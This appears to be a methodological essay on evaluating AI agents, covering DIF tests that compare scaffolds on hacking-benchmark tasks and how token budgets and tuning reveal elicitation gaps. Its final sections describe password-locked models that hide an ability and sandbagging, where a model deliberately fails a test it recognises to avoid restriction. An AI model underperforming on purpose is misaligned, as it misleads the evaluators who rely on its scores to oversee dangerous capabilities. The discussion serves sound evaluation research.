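Suppose strong students answer a question correctly 80% of the time and weak students 30% of the time, whichever school they attend. School A has 80 strong students and 20 weak ones, while School B has 20 strong and 80 weak. In School A, 70% of students answer correctly, compared with 40% in School B. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability. It disappears if the examiner compares strong students with strong students and weak with weak. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for people who write tests, uses real data to show that two groups can differ significantly in total score even when no question is biased.

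If a gap remains after this matching, the question has DIF. For example, a mathematics question with long, complicated wording might be harder for students still learning the language than for native speakers who do equally well on the rest of the test.

For agents, matching removes both the scaffold's general effect and any overall difference between the models, leaving the extra difficulty of one task in one scaffold.

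### The statistical model

Item response theory gives a precise way to write this down. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a pass are the test-taker's ability *θ* minus the item's difficulty *b*. A DIF test adds a term for the group:

log-odds of a pass = *θ* − *b* + *δG*

*G* is 0 for runs in the native scaffold and 1 for runs in a plain one. If *δ* is 0, the task has no DIF. If *δ* is −1, a run that would have a 50% chance of success in the native scaffold has a 27% chance in the plain one, even with the same ability on other tasks.

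More elaborate versions also give each item a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and a floor, which is the chance of passing it by luck. An agent is unlikely to guess a secret string, but some agent tasks do have a floor, since the do-nothing agent passed some tasks on τ-bench.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so testers often replace it with *R*, the number of other items that the test-taker passed. They leave out the item under test, because an unfair item would otherwise distort the matching. This turns the model into an ordinary logistic regression:

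log-odds of a pass = *β*₀ + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃(*R* × *G*)

Here *β*₂ is a disadvantage that is constant across ability levels, and *β*₃ lets the disadvantage grow or shrink as ability rises. Agents could easily show a disadvantage that grows with ability. For example, a scaffold that breaks only at the last step of an attack affects only the agents strong enough to get that far.

### A worked example

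Suppose the invoicing task is one of 40 tasks in a hacking benchmark, and an evaluator suspects that it is unfairly hard in a plain scaffold. The evaluator has 200 complete runs through the benchmark, 100 in each scaffold, and divides them into two levels by how many of the other 39 tasks they passed. Each level contains 50 runs from each scaffold. On the invoicing task, the results are:

| Level on the other tasks | Native passes | Native failures | Plain passes | Plain failures |
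|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Upper | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

At the lower level, the odds of a pass (passes divided by failures) are 0.67 in the native scaffold and 0.25 in the plain one, a ratio of 2.67. At the upper level, the odds are 4 and 1, a ratio of 4. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which two statisticians published in 1959 for studies of disease, combines these into a common odds ratio *α*. For each level, the evaluator multiplies native passes by plain failures and divides by the number of runs at that level, then adds up the results. The evaluator does the same with native failures and plain passes, and divides the first sum by the second:

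*α* = (20×40/100 + 40×25/100) / (30×10/100 + 10×25/100) = 18 / 5.5 = 3.27

Among runs that do equally well on the other tasks, the odds of passing the invoicing task are therefore about 3.3 times as high in the native scaffold. In the Rasch model, this corresponds to a *δ* of about −1.19.

School testers usually convert the odds ratio to another scale, −2.35 × ln(*α*), which gives −2.79 here. The minus sign means that the item favours the reference group, here the native runs. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), a study of about 42,000 questions from US school tests, gives the standard categories. In absolute value, an effect below 1 is negligible, and an effect of at least 1.5 is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. These limits correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. If all 200 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the invoicing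 task would run from −4.3 to −1.3, so the effect would count as large.

The odds ratio of 3.27 doesn't show which scaffold is at fault. The plain scaffold might cut off the output of the export page, or the native scaffold's instructions might reveal the flaw.

### Repeated runs of one model

In a school, 200 completed tests would come from 200 students. An evaluator of agents is more likely to have run a few models many times. Repeated runs of one model are not independent, because a model with a tendency that makes it fail the invoicing task in the plain scaffold will probably fail the same way on most attempts.

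Suppose each set of 50 runs came from five models with ten runs each. If a model's ten runs always ended the same way, the 50 runs would contain only as much information as five independent runs. The 95% interval for the odds ratio would then widen from 1.7–6.1 to 0.45–24. If half the variance in results came from differences between models, the 50 runs would be worth about nine independent ones, and the interval would be 0.75–14. Both wider intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no DIF.

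Different models are not fully independent either, because developers build many of them from the same few base models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found only 869 distinct models among 1,000 on a public leaderboard, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Evaluators who calculate a margin of error by resampling the data should therefore resample whole models or families instead of single runs.

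School testers also have far more test-takers than agent evaluators have models. According to Maeda and Lu, DIF analysis needs at least hundreds, if not thousands, of people in each group for each item. Their comparison of boys and girls averaged more than 1,300 of each per question. With ten independent models in each scaffold and one run per model, the odds ratio would have to be about 17 for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting DIF.

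### Evidence from question-answering benchmarks

The main published evidence on DIF in language models comes from question-and-answer benchmarks with no tools or environment. This evidence can show how DIF testing works on models, but not how much DIF comes from tooling friction.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether small leaderboard gaps between model families depend on the choice of questions. They used five benchmarks and five families of open models, including Qwen and Llama. They split the models into two halves so that no uploader had models in both. Using the first half, they measured how much equally able models from different families differed on each question. Within each group of questions of similar topic and difficulty, they kept the half with the smallest differences. They then rescored the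 second half of the models on these low-DIF questions and compared the ranking with the original.

The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But many pairs that had originally been within 1 percentage point of each other did swap. As a control, Zheng and Yang repeated the rescoring with 1,000 random sets of questions of the same length and composition:

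| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Swapped on low-DIF questions | Swapped on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF questions reversed near-ties almost as often as a coin toss would. On WinoGrande, they reversed near-ties no more often than random questions did. Without that control, WinoGrande's 33.8% reversal rate would have looked like an effect of DIF.

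Differences between families explain only part of the effect. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places more often than in the control, by about 10 percentage points on each of the other four benchmarks. Another ability adjustment reduced the excess for pairs from different families from 17–29 points to 7.5–23 points. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

The flags on individual questions were less stable than the main result. Zheng and Yang split the models into two halves and identified the 20% of questions with the strongest family differences in each. Between 32% and 39% of the top questions in one half were also top questions in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The flags therefore contain real information, but most did not replicate across halves, even with hundreds of models.

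In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used a design closer to a scaffold comparison, because they gave about a hundred small open models the same questions in several languages. The questions were translated mathematics problems (MGSM) and exam questions (Global MMLU). They picked the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, used these as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, and then tested the remaining questions for DIF.

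On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested exam questions were significantly harder or easier than the language's overall difficulty would explain. Because the test left out the most stable quarter of questions, these are about 36% and 24% of all the questions. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 in log-odds, and a school tester would call a shift of 0.64 large. In Maeda and Lu's data, only 6% of questions showed at least moderate DIF between boys and girls, but the question writers had followed guidelines for avoiding it. If agent tasks vary as much between scaffolds as these questions did between languages, the school categories would flag too many tasks to be useful, and ranking tasks by the size of the effect would be better.

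### People against chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared people with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam. They ran each chatbot 20 times and treated the runs as 120 artificial students. Because these were repeated attempts by only six test-takers, the tests overstate the statistical significance of the results.

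Zeinfeld and colleagues tried both Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression. For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the two published lists disagree about which group the question favours. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as disagreement between the methods, but a labelling error seems much more likely. On the chemistry test, the chatbots did worse than the students on every question that Mantel-Haenszel supposedly flagged as favouring chatbots, although the two groups had similar overall averages (76% and 71%).

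Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times and counting how many questions each method still flagged. The published counts show that Mantel-Haenszel raised false alarms in only about 3% of its tests, which is within the 5% that the significance threshold allows, although Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that it was too noisy to use alone because it flagged many different questions once or twice. Logistic regression produced no false alarms on the entrance exam, but it wrongly flagged three chemistry questions in 16% to 22% of the trials. Performance on those three questions had little relation to performance on the rest of the test. The same check is worth running on agents, by randomly splitting the runs from one scaffold into two groups and testing for DIF between them.

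Two chemistry experts then read the questions that logistic regression had flagged. The chatbots did relatively well on questions with clear rules and on those designed to trap students with common misconceptions. They did relatively badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. Most of these differences seem to reflect skill rather than faulty questions. The experts knew which group each question favoured and did not examine unflagged questions for comparison, so they could suggest causes but not test them.

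### No direct test on agent tasks yet

Nobody appears to have published a DIF test that compares scaffolds on individual agent tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It adds a term to the Rasch model to test whether models released after September 2024 do better on hard tasks than their results on easier ones would predict. On METR's tasks, a rise in a single ability explained most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. *CurveShift* could not attribute any remaining effect to the models, because newer models nearly always run in newer scaffolds.

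They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, whose programming-contest problems models answer directly, without a scaffold. There, the newer models gained an extra 0.40 in log-odds on hard problems, enough to raise an 18% success rate to 25%. This isn't evidence about scaffolds, but anyone who ran a DIF test on leaderboard data would face the problem they avoided. If most of the runs in the native scaffold come from newer models, the test could flag a task because of either the scaffold or the models. Running the same models in both scaffolds, a crossed design, avoids this.

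The item response model that Ge and colleagues fitted to agent tasks has no term for a task that is harder in one scaffold, which amounts to setting *δ* to zero everywhere. Its predictions are accurate, but a few tasks could still have strong DIF, and a few combinations of model and scaffold could still have large interactions.

Some of the data for a direct test already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page has task-level results for 192 agents on 89 tasks, and the lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has them for 134 agents on 500 tasks. Ge and colleagues note that many other major agentic benchmarks don't release such results. Even on Terminal-Bench, 22 of the agents had the same result on every task they attempted, so the Rasch model cannot estimate their ability. An analyst would also have to allow for the number of tests, because with a 5% significance threshold, chance alone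 would flag four or five of the 89 tasks.

### Friction that the test misses

A DIF test cannot detect friction that makes every task harder by the same amount. Suppose a plain scaffold lowers the log-odds of success by 1.0 on all 40 tasks. The plain runs then pass fewer of the other tasks used for matching, so the evaluator matches them with weaker native runs. The matched runs succeed about equally often on each task, so the test shows no DIF.

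Buchanan and colleagues found a large scaffold effect that a DIF test might partly miss. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, switching OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Matching would hide the effect of the limited budget if it affected all tasks alike. If it mainly affected long tasks, the test might flag them, though the cause would be the budget rather than the tasks themselves.

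When friction affects most tasks, the test can flag the wrong ones. Suppose the plain scaffold lowers the log-odds of success by 1.0 on eight of a benchmark's ten tasks and leaves the other two unchanged. When the evaluator tests an unchanged task, eight of the nine other tasks are affected, so the matching overcorrects by about 0.9. The unchanged task then appears to favour the plain scaffold by about 0.9, or about 2.1 on the school scale, which is a large effect. Each affected task appears only about 0.2 harder than expected, or 0.5 on the school scale, which is negligible. The evaluator would flag the two unchanged tasks and miss the eight with friction.

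A common remedy is to remove flagged items from the matching score and repeat the test, but in this example that would remove the two sound tasks and make the matching worse. It is safer to match on tasks the evaluator has checked by hand in both scaffolds. The evaluator should also report the overall difference between scaffolds alongside any DIF results, so a general loss doesn't go unnoticed.

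A task that no run passes in either scaffold also gives no information about DIF, because both sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula are zero and the odds ratio is undefined. This is a serious limitation for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a claim that a model lacks a skill relies mostly on tasks it never passes. If the grader rejects every correct answer, or the vulnerable server never starts, a DIF test won't find the fault.

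### Flags that reflect a real skill

A flagged task may also be sound. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of a question, then examined which words drove the predictions. Many of these words belonged to small topics the test was supposed to cover. If one group of students knows more geometry than another group with the same total score, geometry questions will show DIF, but deleting them would make the mathematics test worse. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased.

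The same thing can happen with models because a single score combines several abilities. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, that differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, though one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logical deduction. Suppose a hacking benchmark has 30 website tasks and ten on memory flaws, and one company's models are especially good at memory flaws. If an evaluator matches them with another company's models on total score, all ten memory tasks may show DIF although nothing is wrong with the tasks. Matching only on the other memory tasks would help, but it would leave just nine tasks for measuring ability.

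Zheng and Yang dealt with this by allowing for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark. That is feasible with thousands of models and questions, but not with eight models and 40 tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of fitting item response models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable conclusions about individual items when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Agent evaluations usually test few models, whose abilities often form clusters, such as a weak older generation and a strong new one.

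Running the same models in both scaffolds rules out differences between the models as an explanation, but the scaffolds may require different skills for the same task. If the native scaffold keeps a list of passwords the agent has tried and the plain one does not, a task with many passwords could show DIF because the plain scaffold requires better record-keeping. Whether that is friction depends on the claim, as it did for the command format and the debugger.

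### Choosing which transcripts to read

DIF is therefore most useful for choosing which transcripts to read. A false flag then wastes an hour of reading but does not change the score.

An evaluator with only a few models doesn't need the full statistical test. Suppose a model passes the invoicing task in seven of ten attempts in its native scaffold and in two of ten in a plain one, while its success rate on the other tasks falls only from 60% to 50%. In log-odds, its success rate falls by 2.2 on the invoicing task and by 0.4 on the others, so the invoicing drop is 1.8 larger than expected, with a standard error of about 1.05. This is weak evidence of DIF, but the evaluator can calculate this difference for every task, average it over the models, and start by reading the tasks with the largest differences in either direction.

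For each flagged task, the evaluator should compare a pass in one scaffold with a failure by the same model in the other, and find where the two attempts diverge. If the failed attempt received a cut-off file listing, the evaluator can fix the listing and rerun every attempt at the task. If the scaffold's prompt gave the successful attempt a hint, the pass is the result to correct. If both attempts had the same information and tools, and the model made a worse choice in one of them, the task should stay as it is. The evaluator should also read some transcripts from unflagged tasks and from tasks that no run passed, because DIF can miss faults in both.

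In *Domain Experts' Interpretations of Assessment Bias*, Xie, Davidson and colleagues say that testing companies typically use DIF to find questions to remove. The researchers instead asked experts on an online computer-science course to interpret the flagged questions. Zheng and Yang warn that their own results don't justify removing questions, and that the low-DIF questions are not a better test than the full set.

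Deleting tasks would be especially risky in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a model passes three of 40 hacking tasks in its native scaffold and none in a plain one. Those three tasks would probably show the largest differences between scaffolds, and deleting them would remove the only evidence that the model could hack.

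## Raising budget and elicitation effort to find the reachable capability

A model that passes three of 40 hacking tasks might pass ten if it had more tokens, or if someone spent a month improving its tools. A capable attacker could provide both, so an evaluator making claims about such an attacker has to estimate how much the score would rise.

### A gap for a stated attacker

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Its size depends on who does the elicitation and what resources they have. If an evaluator measures a 10% success rate on a set of network attacks, a criminal group with $5,000 and two weeks might get the same model to 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. A government agency with thirty engineers and a stolen copy of the model might get it to 45%, a gap of 35 points.

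Attackers differ in their skill at building scaffolds, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power, as UK AISI noted in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). A usable claim therefore describes the attacker, for example "two experienced hackers with a month, $20,000 to spend on running the model, and no means of retraining it".

Evaluators never observe the reachable score directly. Each improvement they find raises their lower bound on it, and any argument that little improvement remains depends on how thoroughly they searched.

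### Tune, freeze, then test

UK AISI wrote its protocol because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over between models or tasks. The protocol is a checklist for researchers, who choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning. They fix glaring failures, check that the agent has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also write up failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

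An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the same tasks they report results on will end up with a prompt that suits those tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks into two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until tuning is over.

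With 40 hacking tasks, that split leaves about ten for the final test. If the model attempts each task once and its true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which is far too large for a decision about a threshold. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. An evaluator with few private tasks would probably do better to tune on public ones, such as Cybench's, and keep nearly all the private ones for the final test.

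Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop tuning once the spurious failures are gone and they have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found that new ones keep appearing. They then freeze the prompt, tools, scaffold and settings, and run the held-out tasks.

A pass rate alone doesn't show what another week of engineering would buy, as UK AISI pointed out in its study of transcripts. One way to find out is to save a copy of the agent at intervals during tuning, and run all the copies on the held-out tasks once the tuning has ended. The results might look like this invented case:

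| Work on the agent | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| 5 days | 34% | 31% |
| 10 days | 41% | 35% |
| 20 days | 52% | 36% |

The last ten days added 11 points on the development tasks but only 1 on the held-out tasks, so most of that work overfitted the agent to the development tasks. METR treats a much higher development score as a warning sign of overfitting. The evaluator would report 36% and add that the curve flattened after about ten days for this team and the methods it tried.

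METR also recommends running the whole procedure on an older model whose abilities are well known, to check that the score comes out about right. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR further suggests that a second team later try to beat the score, which seems a better test because the first team can only rule out improvements it thought of.

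Better elicitation can raise a model's score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%. The forecasters therefore made two predictions of future progress, a low-elicitation one based on their own scaffold and a high-elicitation one that also included the best leaderboard results.

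Some of the 29-point gap may not carry over to other work, because the best scaffolds often had separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and retrying, which their designers wrote with this benchmark in mind. But an attacker would also build tools for a particular job, so an estimate of the capability they could reach should include at least part of the gain.

### Plotting success against budget

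Engineering takes people's time, but raising the token budget takes only money. An evaluator can also get a whole curve from one set of long runs. They record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, and for any smaller budget *B* they count the attempts that had succeeded by then:

success rate at *B* = (attempts that succeeded within *B* tokens) / (all attempts)

This is an approximation, because an agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens may work differently from one that has 50 million.

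UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, used such curves in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each tested models released through November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier conversation so the agent could keep going.

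Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. Older models also benefited, but less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that no tested model could solve them.

These long runs were fairly cheap. At the 50-million limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few near $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which seems affordable for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

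UK AISI gives three caveats. The results cover only hacking tasks. The experiment doesn't show precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although comparing models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters. There were enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens. The cost of an attempt would rise from $60 at 50 million tokens to nearly $800, which a government agency could easily pay. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds that far, but a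 budget that looks generous to an evaluator may still be small for an attacker.

### Where to stop paying

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a huge one, the evaluator pays for agents that made a fatal mistake long ago. The lowest cost lies somewhere in between, as in this invented task with 100 attempts:

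| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1 | $50 |
| 10 million | $2 | 10 | $20 |
| 50 million | $8 | 20 | $40 |

UK AISI suggests that the lowest point can help evaluators avoid overspending. It is a good guide to what an attack would cost a criminal who cares about profit, but evaluators shouldn't stop there if they want to claim that a model can't do something, because here they would miss half of the successes. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens yields ten more successes for $600, or $60 each, which a determined attacker would be willing to pay.

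An evaluator interested in the reachable capability should instead continue until the curve flattens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, offer a definition of flat. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase:

slope = [success at the limit − success at half the limit] / log₁₀(2)

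If success rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 41.5% at 50 million, the slope is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

That standard is so strict that luck can change the label. In a set of 71 tasks with five attempts at each, one late success adds 0.28 points and the curve counts as flat, but a second makes it count as still rising. With only 12 tasks, one late success in 60 attempts is enough. The curve itself, drawn with its margin of error, is therefore more informative than the label.

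### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, used 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks in one simple scaffold, with ten attempts at each task. For hacking, the researchers reused the institute's earlier results from ten models on 71 short tasks and five models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network.

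The experiments differed from the usual way of running these tests in three ways. First, the token limit was larger, at 5 to 30 million per attempt in the main experiment and up to 100 million for The Last Ones. Second, when the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Third, agents could submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of the main runs, the agent learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other half it got no feedback. A separate model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

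The gain from going beyond the usual budget varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
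| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software are small because evaluators already give those benchmarks large budgets, and most of the benefit comes before the comparison starts. UK AISI's later article, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 tasks and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

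Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, at 25 points when the agent got feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. Part of the 25-point gain must come from guessing until something works, which is little evidence of expert knowledge. In hacking, however, guessing and checking is a normal method, and the target usually shows whether an exploit has worked.

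### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model's ability

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analyzed, greater reliability on all but HealthBench, and greater efficiency on only four.

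Suppose an older model can manage tasks that take a person up to two hours, and a newer one can manage ten-hour tasks. If the budget runs out on anything longer than two hours, the two models look alike. With a larger budget, the older model would still fail the longer tasks, but the newer one could complete those of up to ten hours. Better efficiency can shrink this difference, because a newer model that fits more into the same budget gains less from a larger one. A larger budget therefore won't always help the newer model more, and UK AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

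UK AISI's time horizons show how a token budget can affect a headline figure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives horizons for an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, rather than the 50% METR uses. With token use deliberately capped at 2.5 million, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

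In its later article, the institute recalculated horizons at 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper, so a horizon that seemed to double every 80 days under the cap would be doubling every 50 days.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the 14-hour estimate is weak. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and most of their times were estimated or based on very few people. The institute had kept the cap partly because it could not calculate horizons without it. Its later method can, but with so few long tasks to constrain the estimate, the result must depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

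### When needing more tokens shows weak skill

An agent that needs 40 million tokens for a task that another completes with 4 million is a worse hacker in an ordinary sense, even if an attacker could afford the extra tokens. So when attempts run out of tokens, an evaluator has to decide whether the cause is tooling friction or weak skill.

Evaluators can check a token limit by comparing it with the fewest tokens any agent has needed to succeed on similar tasks. UK AISI plotted this minimum for 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and it rose with the time a skilled person would take. If the limit is below the minimum for tasks of that length, a failure is almost no evidence about skill, because no known agent could have finished. No model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

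The time a task takes a human predicts an agent's token use too loosely to set a budget on its own. UK AISI says a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens and an hour-long one uses millions, a thousandfold rise. But it also reports a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, and even at 1.0 a task 60 times as long would need only 60 times the tokens. In the May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, though each would take an expert at least eight hours.

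The transcripts show more directly whether an attempt needed more budget. Suppose two attempts at the invoicing task both stop at the limit. In one, the agent has just logged in as administrator and is searching for the secret. In the other, it has spent a million tokens requesting the same refused file names. The first agent probably needed more budget, while the second needed a better idea. In many failures in the joint testing exercise, the model likewise repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

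How unsuccessful attempts end also helps show whether a larger budget would matter. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, between 92% and 100% of the unsuccessful attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, so more tokens would have done little for them. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts with feedback had used up the budget, and some of these might have succeeded with a larger one.

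Inefficiency also matters more for some claims than others. A tenfold difference in cost would hardly matter for one well-funded attack on a power grid, but it could decide whether thousands of cheap attacks on small businesses are worth making. A slow, repetitive attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it. UK AISI's simulated networks were undefended, so those tests didn't penalize agents for activity that defenders might have noticed.

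### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can make these judgements only if evaluators report the model, budget and setup, and most evaluators don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The researchers could analyse the full text of 4,766 of them. They used a language model to extract the details and checked samples against human coding.

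Among the full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had access to any, and 18% of all the full-text papers gave the date of the tests. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. Most of these papers were not agentic evaluations, and hacking evaluations by specialist institutes are usually better documented. But over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so readers can easily take a weak result from an unreported setup as a finding about what AI can't do.

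Gringras and Salahshoor also used Epoch AI's index of general capability to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time. The median lag was 10.45 points, on an index where Claude Opus 4.5 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by roughly 8. The size of the lag depends on their assumption that tests took place 180 days before publication when a paper gave no test date. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median was 3.5 points.

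They call this a "publication elicitation gap", but the lag measures which model researchers chose, not how well they elicited it. A researcher who ran the newest model with no tools and a tiny budget would show no lag. Their calculation of how small losses compound is more relevant to elicitation. If each of nine settings preserves 90% of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains. Real losses overlap, because a larger budget can partly make up for a poor scaffold. The calculation therefore shows how a low score could arise, but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

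### Why a flat curve is not a ceiling

Suppose an evaluator has done all of this, and success stops rising at 30%. The curve shows that more tokens stopped helping this agent, with these tools, used in this way. A limit on turns, a timeout or a bad summary of the earlier conversation would also flatten the curve.

On HealthBench, success hardly changed as single attempts grew longer. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one produced a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. That figure counts the best of ten answers, which a patient couldn't reliably pick out. An attacker choosing among ten attempted exploits often could, because a working exploit is easy to recognise. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, separate attempts added only 3 to 6 points, and newer models generally gained less from them than older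 ones did.

An untried method can also succeed where several others have failed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability. Some were password-locked, meaning they performed badly unless the prompt contained a specific password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting recovered the hidden ability, while steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. An evaluator who used only prompting on that task would have seen no improvement, however many prompts they tried, and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

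This is a serious problem for claims about attackers who can retrain a model. If the developer plans to publish the model or thinks someone might steal it, the evaluator has to include fine-tuning in the effort they plot. If attackers will only ever use the model through a service that doesn't offer retraining, the developer can leave fine-tuning out of the claim about what those attackers could achieve.

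### What attackers could elicit and what deployment could unlock

The hidden abilities in that experiment were artificial, but a model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might fail a task because it recognises a test and concludes that a high score would lead the developer to restrict it. NAAIMES warns that a model's behaviour can change when something in the prompt suggests a test, and that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

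A run of failures could be due to missing skill, tooling friction, or sandbagging. Better tools would remove the friction but might not affect the sandbagging.

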